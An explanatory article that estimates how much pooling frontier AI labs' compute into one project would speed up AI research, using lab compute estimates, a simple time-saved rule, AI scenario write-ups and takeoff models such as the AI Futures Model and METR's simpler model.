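# How much would merging frontier AI labs' compute speed up AI research?

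## What would pooling compute change inside an AI project?

Merging frontier AI labs' compute means giving one project control of the AI chips that several companies now use separately. Compute is the processing capacity of those chips, or the amount of calculation a developer does with them. Frontier labs are the companies that build the most capable AI models, and the five with the most compute are probably OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs and xAI. A government might order such a merger to reach some level of AI capability sooner, and would want to know how much sooner.

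If four labs handed their chips to a national project, how many months this saved would depend on what the project did with them. The number of chips alone would not be enough to estimate the time saved.

The legal route to pooling compute matters little here. jhallard, who worked for some years on the technical side of a frontier AI lab, assumes in *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?* (2026) that a government with enough at stake can rewrite the law or invoke emergency powers. Chips also pass between labs by ordinary contract. Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, which holds compute equal to about 300,000 Nvidia H100 chips, according to *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of their hardware and rent the rest from cloud companies, so merging those two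 would largely mean taking over leases.

The usual measure of such a pool is the compute multiple, which is the merged project's compute divided by that of the largest lab before the merger. Four labs with equal compute give a multiple of 4, but four labs with 4, 3, 2 and 1 units give only 2.5, because the largest lab would have had 4 of the 10 units without the merger.

### What a lab does with its chips

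*Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast AI progress, estimates how a leading lab modeled on OpenAI divides its compute among different uses. Dean calls the breakdown a best guess, and the figures for the end of 2027 assume that AI systems have taken over most AI research by then. The last column below adds what extra chips would do in each use.

| Use of compute | 2024 | End of 2027 | What more chips would add |
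|---|---|---|---|
| Training runs for new models | 40% | 20% | Larger runs, or more of them |
| Generating synthetic training data | 20% | 22% | More material to train on |
| Research experiments | 4% | 35% | More tests at the same time |
| Running AI research assistants | 1% | 6% | More copies at work |
| Serving customers | 33% | 13% | More use of finished products |
| Monitoring | 2% | 4% | More checks on what models do |

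A training run produces a new model by adjusting its internal numbers over a very large amount of data. Dean estimates that OpenAI's main 2024 run used the equivalent of 100,000 H100s running for four months. Experiments are mostly smaller runs that test whether a new method works and whether it still works at larger scale. Synthetic data is training material that existing models generate.

Dean's 4% for experiments looks low beside the companies' own spending. Denain and Wu (2026) estimated in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, of which roughly $500 million went to the final training runs for released models. At two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, final runs made up 22.6% and 12.3% of this spending. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data, basic research and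 unreleased models.

Part of the gap comes from different definitions. Dean's 40% covers the whole effort to build the next large model, whereas Denain and Wu count only the run that ended in a product. Epoch AI excludes the "derisking runs" that a lab does to prepare for the final run, though a lab could reasonably classify those as either training or experiments. Denain and Wu also measure spending rather than computation. Chips sit idle more often during experiments, between runs or after a failed job, so experiments account for a smaller share of computation than of spending. Even so, the final run is a small part of what a lab spends on research compute, and a merged project would inherit a lot of capacity that labs now use for experiments.

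AI research assistants, mostly agents that write code and run experiments, used a trivial share of chips in 2024 but no longer do. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that by mid-August the company's research organisation was getting 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour. Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* found that this use, valued at the prices OpenAI charges outside customers, was still rising steeply.

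A merged project could keep serving the labs' customers, or it could shut down their products and use those chips for research. According to reported figures in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI used about half of its 2025 compute for research and development and half to serve its products. Epoch AI's figures for Anthropic that year are $4.1 billion for research and development and $2.7 billion for serving customers. Shutting down the products would roughly double the research compute of a lab with OpenAI's split, but any lab could do that without merging. An estimate that attributes this gain to the merger therefore combines the effects of two separate policies.

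People disagree about how easily labs can move chips from serving customers to research. A guest on ChinaTalk, a technology-policy newsletter, said that research and deployment constantly compete for compute inside the labs. A commenter objected that research teams get their compute budgets in advance and queue enough experiments to keep the chips busy. Both can be right, since budgets can be fixed for a given month and a new owner can still change later ones.

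Chips can move quickly from one kind of research to another. In August 2026 OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons. Within a week the chips allotted to Astra-class reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) fell by 59.2%, and about 85% of the chips Astra lost went to other models. This happened inside one company, on systems its staff already knew, so chips from a rival's data centre would presumably take longer to put to use.

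### Effective compute and its two factors

Forecasters combine two sources of AI progress, training compute and software efficiency, into a quantity called effective compute. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a mathematical model of how AI progress speeds up as AI takes over AI research, multiplies the two. Training compute is the compute a developer uses for the large runs that produce new models. Software efficiency is how much capability the developer gets from a given amount of training compute. If a better method needs only 100 chips to produce a model that used to need 300, software efficiency has tripled. A lab that also uses ten times as much training compute has thirty times the effective compute.

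According to Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, a gain in effective compute from better algorithms can provide more copies of a model for the same money, faster copies, or more intelligent ones, with a trade-off among them.

Pooling chips affects the two factors differently. Suppose the merged project has four times the chips of the largest lab and uses four times as many in its next training run, for the same number of weeks. The resulting model has four times the effective compute it would otherwise have had, without any new ideas. This gain happens once, and only if a single run can use all those chips. Dean doubts that OpenAI could have trained across its data centres in 2024, because it rented from at least three providers and the sites were probably not well enough connected. Chips that four companies had installed separately would raise the same problem.

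If the project gives the extra chips to experiments instead, its models don't improve immediately, but researchers can find improvements faster, which speeds up growth in software efficiency. In the AI Futures Project's model, that growth depends on three inputs: experiment compute, coding labour, and research taste, meaning skill at choosing experiments and learning from their results. Extra experiment compute doesn't help a team that can't write the code for more experiments or has no good ones to run. It can still matter a lot. Industry researchers interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) expected limited experiment compute to slow progress even with abundant digital researchers, since finding a better algorithm often takes runs that use a lot of compute.

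The two factors are not wholly separate, and simply multiplying them leaves out their interaction. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* points out that some innovations, such as the transformer (the network design behind today's language models), give larger efficiency gains as training compute rises. The same idea could then be worth more to a merged project than to any of the labs that formed it.

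### Serial and parallel work

If ten experiments each need a week on one block of chips, a lab with a single block needs ten weeks to run them all. A lab with ten blocks can run them at the same time and finish in one week.

If instead the design of each experiment depends on the result of the one before, the ten experiments take ten weeks, and the other nine blocks sit idle or do something else. The time that such a chain of steps takes is serial time, and work that a lab can do side by side is parallel. Most research presumably falls between these cases. If the team can plan the ten experiments in two rounds of five, with the second round depending on the first, the work takes two weeks whether the team has five blocks or fifty.

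Extra chips can sometimes shorten a single experiment too, by spreading it over more hardware. This stops helping when the chips spend too much of their time exchanging data. AI research assistants face a similar limit. Dean estimates that with 1,000 powerful, hypothetical 2027 chips, a lab could run either about 440,000 copies of a large model at 45 tokens (fragments of words) per second each, or about 1,000 copies 30 times faster, at 1,350 tokens per second. Another 1,000 chips would double the number of copies at either speed, but would not double the faster copies' speed to 2,700 tokens per second, because communication between chips already limits how many chips a lab can usefully spread one model across.

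So a merger mainly lets a lab run more experiments at once. Epoch AI estimates that a lab with a million H100-equivalents could carry out dozens of training runs the size of GPT-4's, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, at the same time. But if all the runs start together, none can be designed using the others' results.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* describes two separate obstacles. A fixed stock of chips limits how many experiments can run in parallel, and each new generation of models takes time to train. Pooling compute directly eases the first. It helps with the second only if the project uses the extra chips to finish a training run of the old size sooner. A project that instead trains a larger model for the same number of weeks saves no time on the run itself.

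### Research speed and head start

In discussions of a merger, "how much faster" can refer to either research speed or a head start. Research speed is the rate at which software efficiency improves, relative to the rate without a merger. At a research speed of 2, one year brings as much software progress as two years would have brought otherwise. A head start is how much earlier the merged project reaches a given capability than the leading lab would have alone. The minister in the example wants to know the head start.

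The head start from a merger depends on how far away the goal is as well as on research speed, so an estimate of it is incomplete unless the capability is specified. If all progress came from software and the merger made research 1.5 times as fast, a capability that the leading lab would have reached in six months would take four, a head start of two months. A capability two years away would take sixteen months, a head start of eight.

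Quadrupling a project's compute gives it a larger stock of chips. Those chips speed up research only through the experiments and AI assistants they run, and the speedup depends on how much of the work can be done in parallel and what the researchers can do with more compute. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI quadrupled its computing power in 2024 and again in 2025. At that pace, a fourfold pool would give OpenAI the chips it would otherwise have had about a year later. Its software would still be this year's, so it would be less than a year ahead in capability on the day of the merger. Whether that lead then grows depends on research speed.

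A merger can delay some capabilities even if it speeds up research overall. If the move stops all research for three months, and research then runs at 1.5 times the leading lab's speed, the merged project would take nine months from the start of the merger to catch up with where that lab would have been alone. Any capability the lab would have reached before then would arrive later.

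## How much compute would a merger add, and how do scenarios turn that into time?

At the end of 2025 the five largest labs together had about 3.5 times the compute of OpenAI, the largest of them. That figure comes from adding up Epoch AI's September 2026 estimates for individual labs. The last column below gives the compute multiple when each lab joins the ones above it.

| Lab | Compute in use, December 2025 (H100-equivalents) | 90% interval | Multiple with the labs above |
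|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 1.0 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 1.9 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 2.6 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 3.2 |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 3.5 |

The true multiple could well be lower. OpenAI has disclosed the electrical power of its data centres, but for Google DeepMind and Meta, Epoch AI has to estimate how much of the parent company's hardware goes to the AI lab. If DeepMind's compute were at the top of its estimated range, it would be the largest lab and the multiple would drop to 2.8.

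The sum also treats the labs' chips as interchangeable. According to Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026), the conversion to H100 equivalents compares each chip's peak speed at 8-bit arithmetic with that of an Nvidia H100. Google's TPUv7, for instance, counts as about 2.3 H100s, but software that runs well on Nvidia's chips usually needs reworking to run well on Google's.

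These figures are a year old, and the labs have grown a lot since. OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, and Anthropic has been growing quickly too. This growth probably changes the multiple less than one might expect. If OpenAI quadrupled its compute during 2026, Anthropic matched it and the other three labs tripled theirs, the five together would have 3.4 times OpenAI's compute. Anthropic's lease of the Colossus 1 data centre doesn't change the total, because it only moves chips from one member of the pool to another.

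### Cloud companies and customers

The five labs use less than half of the world's AI compute, so a government could assemble a larger pool by also taking cloud companies' chips. Epoch AI found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. It estimates that about 16 million H100-equivalents were running then if chips take three months to go into service after sale, or 12 million if they take six. A 71% share of that would be 8.5 to 11.4 million, or roughly 5 to 6.5 times OpenAI's compute. This already includes most of what OpenAI and Anthropic rent, so adding the labs' 6.1 million would count many chips twice.

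Most of these chips are used for something other than frontier AI. Google says about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, and Meta uses many of its chips to choose which posts and ads people see. A government that took the whole 71% would take compute away from many ordinary businesses, a much bigger step than merging AI labs.

Google could get part of this gain without a merger. Epoch AI estimates that Google had about 4 million H100-equivalents in operation, and DeepMind probably used 1.6 million of them. If Google gave DeepMind the rest, DeepMind would have 2.5 times its current compute and more than twice OpenAI's.

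Serving the labs' own customers has less effect on the multiple. If every lab keeps half its chips for customers, as OpenAI did in 2025, the merged project has half of 6.1 million for research and OpenAI alone would have half of 1.7 million, so the multiple is still 3.5. If the project also closed the products, it would have about seven times OpenAI's research compute, with a factor of 3.5 coming from merging and a factor of two from closing them.

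Microsoft and Amazon run OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for their own cloud customers, and the lab figures leave out the chips they use for this. Epoch AI roughly estimates that counting these chips would add a quarter to each of the two labs' totals. This would lower the five-lab multiple slightly, to about 3.1, because the largest lab would gain more than the others.

So a merger that takes only the labs' chips gives a multiple of about 3 to 3.5, and one that also takes cloud companies' chips could give 5 or more. If a minister pooled the five labs' chips, added 850,000 H100-equivalents of cloud capacity, and kept the labs' products running, the project would have four times OpenAI's compute.

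### Epoch AI's "Manhattan Project" estimate

Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, estimated how large a training run the US government could manage by the end of 2027. They assumed the government would start the project, consolidate private companies' AI compute, and raise spending to the share of the economy that the Manhattan Project or the Apollo programme took at its peak. They also assumed ample political support so they could examine the physical limits.

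Berg and Ho supposed that the project spends the same share of US GDP as Apollo did at its peak, about 0.8%, which would be $244 billion a year now. They assumed that this spending lasts three years, that 80% of it goes on hardware, and that a dollar buys 30% more computing power each year. If all the chips the project buys work on one training run for 100 days at 40% of their peak speed, the run uses 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP. A FLOP (floating-point operation) is a single step of arithmetic, and the number of FLOP is the usual measure of a run's size.

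Their other estimate started from Nvidia's sales. They estimated that the AI training hardware already in the United States was worth about $99 billion after depreciation, and that the trend in Nvidia's revenue implied about $230 billion of additional hardware a year. By the end of 2027 this would total about 27 million H100-equivalents, enough for a 100-day training run of 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP. Their headline figure of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP lies between the two results.

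The last physical limit Berg and Ho examined was electricity. They assumed a run at a single site, the hardest case to supply, and calculated that 27 million H100-equivalents would need 7.4 gigawatts, more than the 5.7 gigawatts New York City uses on average. But US companies already planned to install 8.8 gigawatts of new gas-fired generation in 2027, and the government could give the project priority. They concluded that chips would limit the project before power did.

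A training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would use about 10,000 times as much compute as GPT-4's and 500 times as much as the largest run known in July 2025. Epoch AI had previously asked whether training compute could keep growing fourfold a year and reach roughly this scale at the end of the decade. Reaching it by the end of 2027 would be about two years ahead of that schedule.

Merging accounts for only part of those two years. At fourfold annual growth, a run that arrives two years early is sixteen times as large as the trend predicts for that date. Berg and Ho also estimated the effect of consolidation alone, assuming the project got no extra electricity and gave its largest run the same share of its compute as labs do now. The project would have 4 to 5 times the compute of the largest existing project, which would bring scaling forward by about a year.

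That leaves a factor of 3 or 4 to explain. More money can't explain much of it, because Berg and Ho found that Apollo-level spending was about what the trend in Nvidia's US sales would produce anyway. The rest presumably comes from using nearly all the chips for one training run, whereas a lab today would keep most of them for experiments and customers. A lab could make that choice without merging, though few would want to.

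Their multiple of 4 to 5 is higher than the 3.5 that Epoch AI's newer figures give for five labs. Berg and Ho don't list which companies they counted, so the difference could come from cloud chips or from the poorer data available in mid-2025. They also noted that a war over Taiwan could cut off the chip supply, that so much extra demand could push up prices, and that the trial runs needed before such a large jump would take additional time.

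### Turning a multiple into months

Berg and Ho don't write out a formula, but their figure of about a year matches a simple rule:

**time saved = log(compute multiple) / log(yearly growth factor of compute)**

The growth factor is how much the leading lab's compute multiplies each year. If it is 4, the lab will have 4 times its present compute in one year and 16 times in two. The rule gives the number of years the lab would have needed to reach the pool's size on its own. Both logarithms can use any base, as long as it is the same one.

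For the minister's project, the multiple is 4. If the leading lab's compute also grows fourfold a year, the time saved is log 4 / log 4, or one year. Berg and Ho's range of 4 to 5 gives 12 to 14 months. The table below applies the rule to several pools and growth rates.

| Compute multiple | Compute grows 2.5 times a year | 3 times a year | 4 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 12 months | 10 months | 8 months |
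| 3.5 (five labs) | 16 months | 14 months | 11 months |
| 4 (the minister's project) | 18 months | 15 months | 12 months |
| 6.5 (five largest chip owners) | 25 months | 20 months | 16 months |

If compute grows fourfold a year, each doubling of the pool saves only six months. A pool would need eight times OpenAI's compute to save a year and a half, and sixteen times to save two years.

The yearly growth rate matters about as much as the size of the pool, and forecasters disagree on it. OpenAI's recent growth has been fourfold. Dean projected 3.4-fold growth for the leading company through 2027, combining 2.25-fold growth in the world's stock of chips with a 1.5-fold yearly rise in the company's share of it. Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, part of *Situational Awareness*, used roughly threefold growth for the largest training clusters. Depending on which of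 these rates is used, the minister's project saves between 12 and 15 months.

Slower compute growth makes a merger more valuable because the leading lab would take longer to reach the pooled total on its own. Epoch AI thinks growth may slow within a few years. OpenAI and Anthropic together probably used 15–20% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025. If two labs started with a combined 20% and grew a third faster than the world total, they would hold about 80% within five years. After that, they could expand only as fast as the chip industry. A merger at that point would benefit from slow growth but have fewer outside chips to add. If two labs split all the world's AI compute equally, merging them would give only twice the compute of either lab.

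The rule also assumes that the pool grows as fast as the leading lab would have grown alone. This may be wrong, since OpenAI has been growing faster than the industry as a whole. If OpenAI alone would have quadrupled its compute in the year after the merger, but the minister's pool only triples, the multiple falls from 4 to 3 and the time saved falls from twelve months to nine and a half.

### Mergers in AI scenarios

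Scenario writers have described mergers in some detail but rarely quantify the time saved. Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and others published *AI 2027* in April 2025. It follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company that leads the field, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. In one of the story's two endings, OpenBrain slows down to make its AI systems safer and takes over its competitors' compute.

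In that ending, the President invokes the Defense Production Act, a US law that lets the government direct private industry for national defence, in November 2027. The government effectively shuts down the AI projects of the five trailing American companies and sells most of their compute to OpenBrain, whose share of the world's AI compute rises from 20% to 50%. All American compute comes to about 70% of the world total. The scenario leaves out the other 20 points because those chips sit in small clusters, do critical work elsewhere, or would be too hard to gather and secure.

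Going from 20% to 50% is a multiple of 2.5, which is low compared with the 2026 figures. OpenAI had about 11% of the world's operating compute at the end of 2025, so reaching 50% would have meant a multiple of about 4.6. The scenario assumes that by late 2027 the leading company would already have gathered a much larger share by itself, which leaves less for a merger to add.

*AI 2027* states no speedup for the merger. Under the rule, with Dean's 3.4-fold annual growth, multiplying compute by 2.5 would save about nine months. I would not apply that figure to the story, because the rule measures time by the ordinary growth of chip supplies, and by the time of the merger most of OpenBrain's progress comes from software. In the story's other ending, OpenBrain takes nine months to get from an AI that matches the best human programmers to superintelligence.

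Two other passages in *AI 2027* come closer to tying research speed to compute. In August 2027, when the takeover is still only a contingency plan, DeepCent has half of OpenBrain's compute and moves at half its pace, "mainly due to the compute deficit". But DeepCent's AI systems also speed up research only 10 times, against 25 times for OpenBrain's, so the passage doesn't establish that speed is proportional to compute. By February 2028, after the merger, OpenBrain has five times DeepCent's compute. Its best system speeds up research 200 times and DeepCent's 150 times, while American cyberattacks slow China's progress by 40%. The effect of compute can't be separated from these other differences, and neither passage compares OpenBrain with what it would have been without the merger.

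The compute figures may not have mattered much to the plot of AI 2027. In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland recalls that the team finished most of the compute forecast early and used it in the story. He says they could adjust those numbers a bit afterwards without changing much else, whereas changing the dates or takeoff speed would have required a lot of rewriting.

Aschenbrenner, who had worked at an AI lab, described a larger and vaguer merger in *The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*. He predicted that the US government would be running an AI project by 2027 or 2028. The leading labs would merge more or less voluntarily, perhaps through a joint venture with the cloud companies and the government. A few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, and the project would "use every GPU we can find" (GPUs are the type of chip Nvidia sells for AI).

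Aschenbrenner only implies that a merged project would be faster, and gives no number of months. Much of his case for the project rests on protecting it from spies and having a proper chain of command. He also wants the labs to coordinate so that they have enough of a lead to give some of it up if a system looks unsafe, in which case the merger would partly serve to make a delay possible.

Aschenbrenner's own forecasts still yield a figure. In his essay on clusters, the largest cluster grows tenfold every two years, so pooling four times as much compute would be worth about 14 months of growth. He also estimated that the AI chips made in 2024 would almost have been enough for the cluster expected in 2028, if they had all gone to one place. That would have been nearly four years early, but every other buyer in the world would have had to go without chips.

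A newer scenario, AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), has two mergers. OpenBrain now has two close American competitors, Elaris Labs and NeuroMorph, each about a month behind. The competitors' chief executives discuss combining resources to reach superintelligence before OpenBrain, and the two companies merge in October 2027 after a leak about the safety of OpenBrain's best system. In November, with China ahead, the President uses the Defense Production Act to sell most of OpenBrain's compute to the merged company.

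Here too the speedup is implied, since the characters plainly expect more compute to help them catch up but the account of the mergers gives no figure. Elaris starts with more compute than its rivals, so pooling the three companies' compute gives it less than three times what it had. Under the rule, that equals less than nine and a half months of fourfold annual growth. The merged company also devotes 20% of its total compute to alignment and control, meaning work to make AI systems safe and keep them under human direction, so not all of the new compute is used to speed up research.

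### What the rule leaves out

The rule works well for predicting when a training run of a given size becomes possible. If all the pooled chips can work on one run, the minister's engineers can do that run a year before OpenAI could have alone. When Berg and Ho wrote of moving scaling forward, they were also estimating how much sooner a run becomes possible.

The project's lead in capability is shorter than its lead in compute, because its software is not a year ahead. *AI 2027* assumes that about half of normal AI progress comes from better algorithms and half from more compute. On that assumption, a year's growth in compute with no new algorithms produces about six months of normal progress, so the minister would get the large training run a year early but reach a given capability only about six months early.

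On the other hand, the rule doesn't account for how much the extra experiments would speed up research. Useful experiments would stretch the head start beyond six months.

The merger puts the minister's compute one year ahead of where OpenAI's would have been, but it saves a full year only if the project's software is also one year ahead. For a capability that OpenAI would have reached in two years, the minister's researchers must make two years of software progress in one, which requires a research speed of 2. For a capability three years away, they must make three years of progress in two, which requires a research speed of 1.5.

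## How do takeoff models convert extra compute into research speed?

The minister's project is a year ahead of OpenAI in chips. To reach a capability in one year that would take OpenAI two, it needs to do research twice as fast as OpenAI. Takeoff models, such as the AI Futures Project's, can estimate how much four times the chips would speed up research. Their estimates range from about 1.5 times to more than 3 times the speed on the day of the merger, with the speedup shrinking after that.

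### The Jones law

Most of these models use an equation from economics. Charles Jones introduced it in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth* (1995) to describe how researchers add to a society's stock of ideas. For AI software it can take this form:

**growth rate of S = δ × N^λ / S^β**

S is software efficiency and N is the amount of research input, such as the number of researchers. The constant δ only sets the units.

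The exponent λ is the parallelization penalty. If λ is 0.5, four times as many researchers make progress only twice as fast, because some of them repeat each other's work or wait for the same results. The exponent β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5, once software is four times as efficient, the same researchers improve it at half the earlier rate. A lab that wants steady growth has to keep adding researchers or chips.

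For this reason, a merger's effect on research speed wears off. Suppose the merged project's research effort, the N^λ in the formula, is always 1.7 times what the leading lab's would have been. On the first day, it does research 1.7 times as fast as the leading lab would have. But it uses up the easier ideas sooner, so each further improvement takes more work.

How fast the effect fades depends on β. The forecasting model in *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), by the AI evaluation group METR, assumes that software efficiency was growing fivefold a year in January 2026 and that β is between 0.3 and 1. If that growth would have continued without a merger, then after one year the project does research 1.3 times as fast as the leading lab would have with the lowest β, and 1.1 times as fast with the highest. The project's lead keeps growing, but more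 and more slowly, and levels off when its software is between 1.7 and 5.9 times as efficient as the leading lab's would have been.

The timelines model published with *AI 2027* left out this effect. It implied that if AI assistance doubled the pace of software research, growth would stay twice as fast forever. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) reports that the model's developers hadn't realized they were assuming this. Correcting the mistake and lowering their estimates of how much early AI systems help made their forecast for fully automated coding about two years later.

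### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project's newer model replaces the single input N with coding labour, experiment compute and research taste. The calculation goes in steps.

Coding labour (L) is the work of human programmers and AI coding agents together. The model raises it to the power of about 0.5, so four times the coding labour counts as twice as much. It raises experiment compute (C) to the power of 0.65, so four times the compute counts as about 2.5 times as much. It then combines the two into experiment throughput (X), the rate at which the project gets experiments done:

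**X = [a × C^(0.65ρ) + (1 − a) × L^(0.5ρ)]^(1/ρ), with ρ = −0.155**

The weight a, between 0 and 1, sets the importance of compute relative to coding labour, and ρ sets how easily one can replace the other. The usual measure of this ease is the elasticity of substitution, 1/(1 − ρ), which is 0.87 here. With an elasticity of 0, extra chips would be useless without extra coders to match. With an elasticity of 1, doubling compute would always raise throughput by the same percentage, however few coders there were. At 0.87, compute and coding labour are weak complements, so more coders make extra chips slightly more useful, and vice versa.

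Throughput multiplied by research taste gives research effort, which goes into the Jones law in place of N^λ.

We can apply the formula to the minister's merger by setting today's compute and coding labour both to 1 and weighting them equally. Quadrupling compute gives 4^0.65, or 2.46. Raised to the power of −0.155, this becomes 0.870. Averaging it with the 1 for unchanged coding labour gives 0.935, and applying the outer exponent gives 1.54. So four times the compute makes research about 1.5 times as fast. If coding labour quadruples too, research becomes 2.2 times as fast.

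Equal weights probably give compute too little importance. The weight depends on how much faster research would go if coding labour were unlimited and compute stayed the same. The smaller that speedup, the more compute must be holding research back. The developers' 90% interval for that speedup is wide, from 2 to 201 times today's speed. The table shows what different values imply for a fourfold merger, with the other parameters held fixed.

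| Research speed with unlimited coding labour | Weight on compute | Four times the compute | Four times the compute and coding labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 201 | 0.44 | 1.5 | 2.2 |
| 87 (equal weights) | 0.50 | 1.5 | 2.2 |
| 20 (middle of the interval, in ratio terms) | 0.63 | 1.7 | 2.3 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 2.2 | 2.4 |

The bottom row fits the view that AI research is badly short of compute, and the top row fits the view that good programmers are the scarcer input. The speed cannot exceed 2.5 at any weight, because four times the compute counts as at most 4^0.65. The surveys and company data behind these parameters are not assessed here, but 0.63 is a reasonable working weight.

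The minister's project would fall somewhere between the last two columns. The model divides a project's chips in fixed proportions among training, experiments and AI coders, so quadrupling the chips also quadruples the compute for AI coders. But people still do some of the coding, and the model assumes that extra work on one coding task does little to make up for a shortage on another. Total coding labour therefore quadruples only if the project also hires the other labs' programmers.

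Extra coding labour is a poor substitute for compute. With a weight of 0.63, a lab that kept its present compute would need more than 20 times its coding labour to reach a research speed of 1.7.

The project could also change how it divides its chips. Dean expected a leading lab to use 35% of its compute for experiments by the end of 2027. If the merged project started from that share and gave all the added chips to experiments, experiment compute would rise 9.6-fold and research would be 2.4 times as fast, rather than 1.7 times. But without extra chips for training, the project would give up the fourfold gain in effective compute that a larger training run could bring.

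### What the elasticity changes

The elasticity of substitution gets a lot of attention because it affects how far AI systems could speed up research on a fixed stock of chips. Sceptics of a rapid speedup expect compute to limit what automated researchers can do. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* responds that labour can probably replace compute more easily in AI research than economists' estimates from other fields suggest.

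The elasticity matters less for a merger. With the weight still at 0.63, fourfold compute would multiply research speed by 1.8 if the elasticity were 2, and by 1.5 if it were one third. The difference is small because compute only quadruples, and it would be larger if compute grew a hundredfold with the same staff.

### Research taste

Research taste multiplies throughput, so a merger that improved taste would speed up research on top of the gain from chips. The model uses the average taste of a project's researchers, so combining four equally good teams would not improve taste.

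A merged project could instead let only the best quarter of its researchers choose experiments. Under the model's original assumptions, a researcher better than 99.9% of colleagues gets 3.7 times as much value from each experiment as the median researcher. The best quarter would then get about 1.6 times the average value from each experiment, which would raise research speed from 1.7 to 2.8.

This is probably too optimistic. For it to hold, the project would have to know who its best researchers were, and those researchers would have to direct four times as many experiments without choosing worse ones. The same arithmetic implies that any lab could speed up its research by ignoring most of its researchers' ideas. The developers had planned to replace the simple average with something better but ran out of time before publication.

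### The 2026 revisions

The AI Futures Project published three updates in 2026, and none reports a change to the exponents for compute and coding labour. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) mostly moved forecast dates earlier after fast progress in coding.

In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added to the takeoff model the time it takes to train a new AI system with better methods. Software improvements now make a project's AI systems more capable only after a training run, rather than as soon as researchers find them. This makes very fast takeoffs less likely. It also means that if a merger sped up research, the project's AI systems would take a while to become more capable. According to the update, the change also makes it possible to estimate the effects of policies that reduce the compute available for AI development. The same method should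 work for a policy that increases one project's compute.

In their November update, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) reported a serious error in the model's forecasts. METR had estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as in the past, and that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculated from these estimates that AI alone had made overall progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of a speedup that large by November at under 4%. They considered both wrong parameters and wrong model structure as explanations but reached no firm conclusion.

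Which explanation is right matters to the minister because it affects the 1.7 estimate. If coding labour contributes more to research than the model assumes, the model gives compute too much weight, and chips alone would add less than 1.7. If AI systems have better research taste than expected, the estimate can stay at 1.7, because taste multiplies throughput without changing the effect of extra chips on it.

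### METR's simpler model

METR's note keeps the Jones law but reduces the AI Futures Model's 33 parameters to 8. It models research output as human labour raised to one exponent, multiplied by compute raised to another. The exponents add up to between 0.8 and 1, and labour's exponent makes up 12% to 35% of that sum. The note's author, Thomas Kwa, calls the parameter values educated guesses.

That leaves an exponent of 0.52 to 0.88 for compute, so four times the compute makes research between 2.1 and 3.4 times as fast. The middle of Kwa's ranges gives a speedup of 2.6 times. If the merged project also has four times the human labour, research is 3 to 4 times as fast.

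A larger training run adds a little more in this model, because a more capable AI can take over more research tasks. With the middle of Kwa's ranges for early 2026, a fourfold increase in effective compute would raise research output by about another 5%. Running more AI coders adds nothing, because Kwa assumes that tasks AI can do never hold up the work.

Kwa's model gives a much larger benefit from a merger than the AI Futures Model. One possible reason is that it sets the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute to 1 (a Cobb–Douglas relationship). Kwa asked Eli Lifland why the AI Futures Model didn't do the same. In Kwa's paraphrase, Lifland answered that it would implausibly let a fixed staff with infinite compute make infinitely fast progress. Kwa found this less implausible, since a team with infinite compute might need only days or weeks to build superintelligence. Kwa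 also argued that the ratio of labour to compute changes too little over the forecast period to affect the results much.

But giving the AI Futures Model an elasticity of 1 would raise its estimate only from 1.74 to 1.76. Nearly all of the gap comes from how much a small increase in compute raises research speed in each model. In the AI Futures Model, with a weight of 0.63, 1% more compute raises research speed by about 0.4%. In Kwa's model, the middle figure is about 0.7%.

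Kwa found that labour's share has only a modest effect on when AI will automate AI research, because labour and compute are both growing fast. A merger that pools chips but not staff increases only compute, so labour's share matters much more.

### Davidson's model, GATE and a compute-only model

Tom Davidson's *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, an older and broader approach, splits software and hardware research into many tasks. It estimates how much effective compute must grow for AI to go from automating 20% of these tasks to automating all of them. The automated share, experiment compute and the compute that runs AI workers together determine the research input, which a version of the Jones law then converts into software efficiency.

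Davidson's parallelization penalty is an exponent on total research input. If a merger quadruples every research input, research becomes 2.6 times as fast with a penalty of 0.7, and twice as fast with a penalty of 0.5. Quadrupling only the chips speeds up research less, because labour doesn't grow in proportion.

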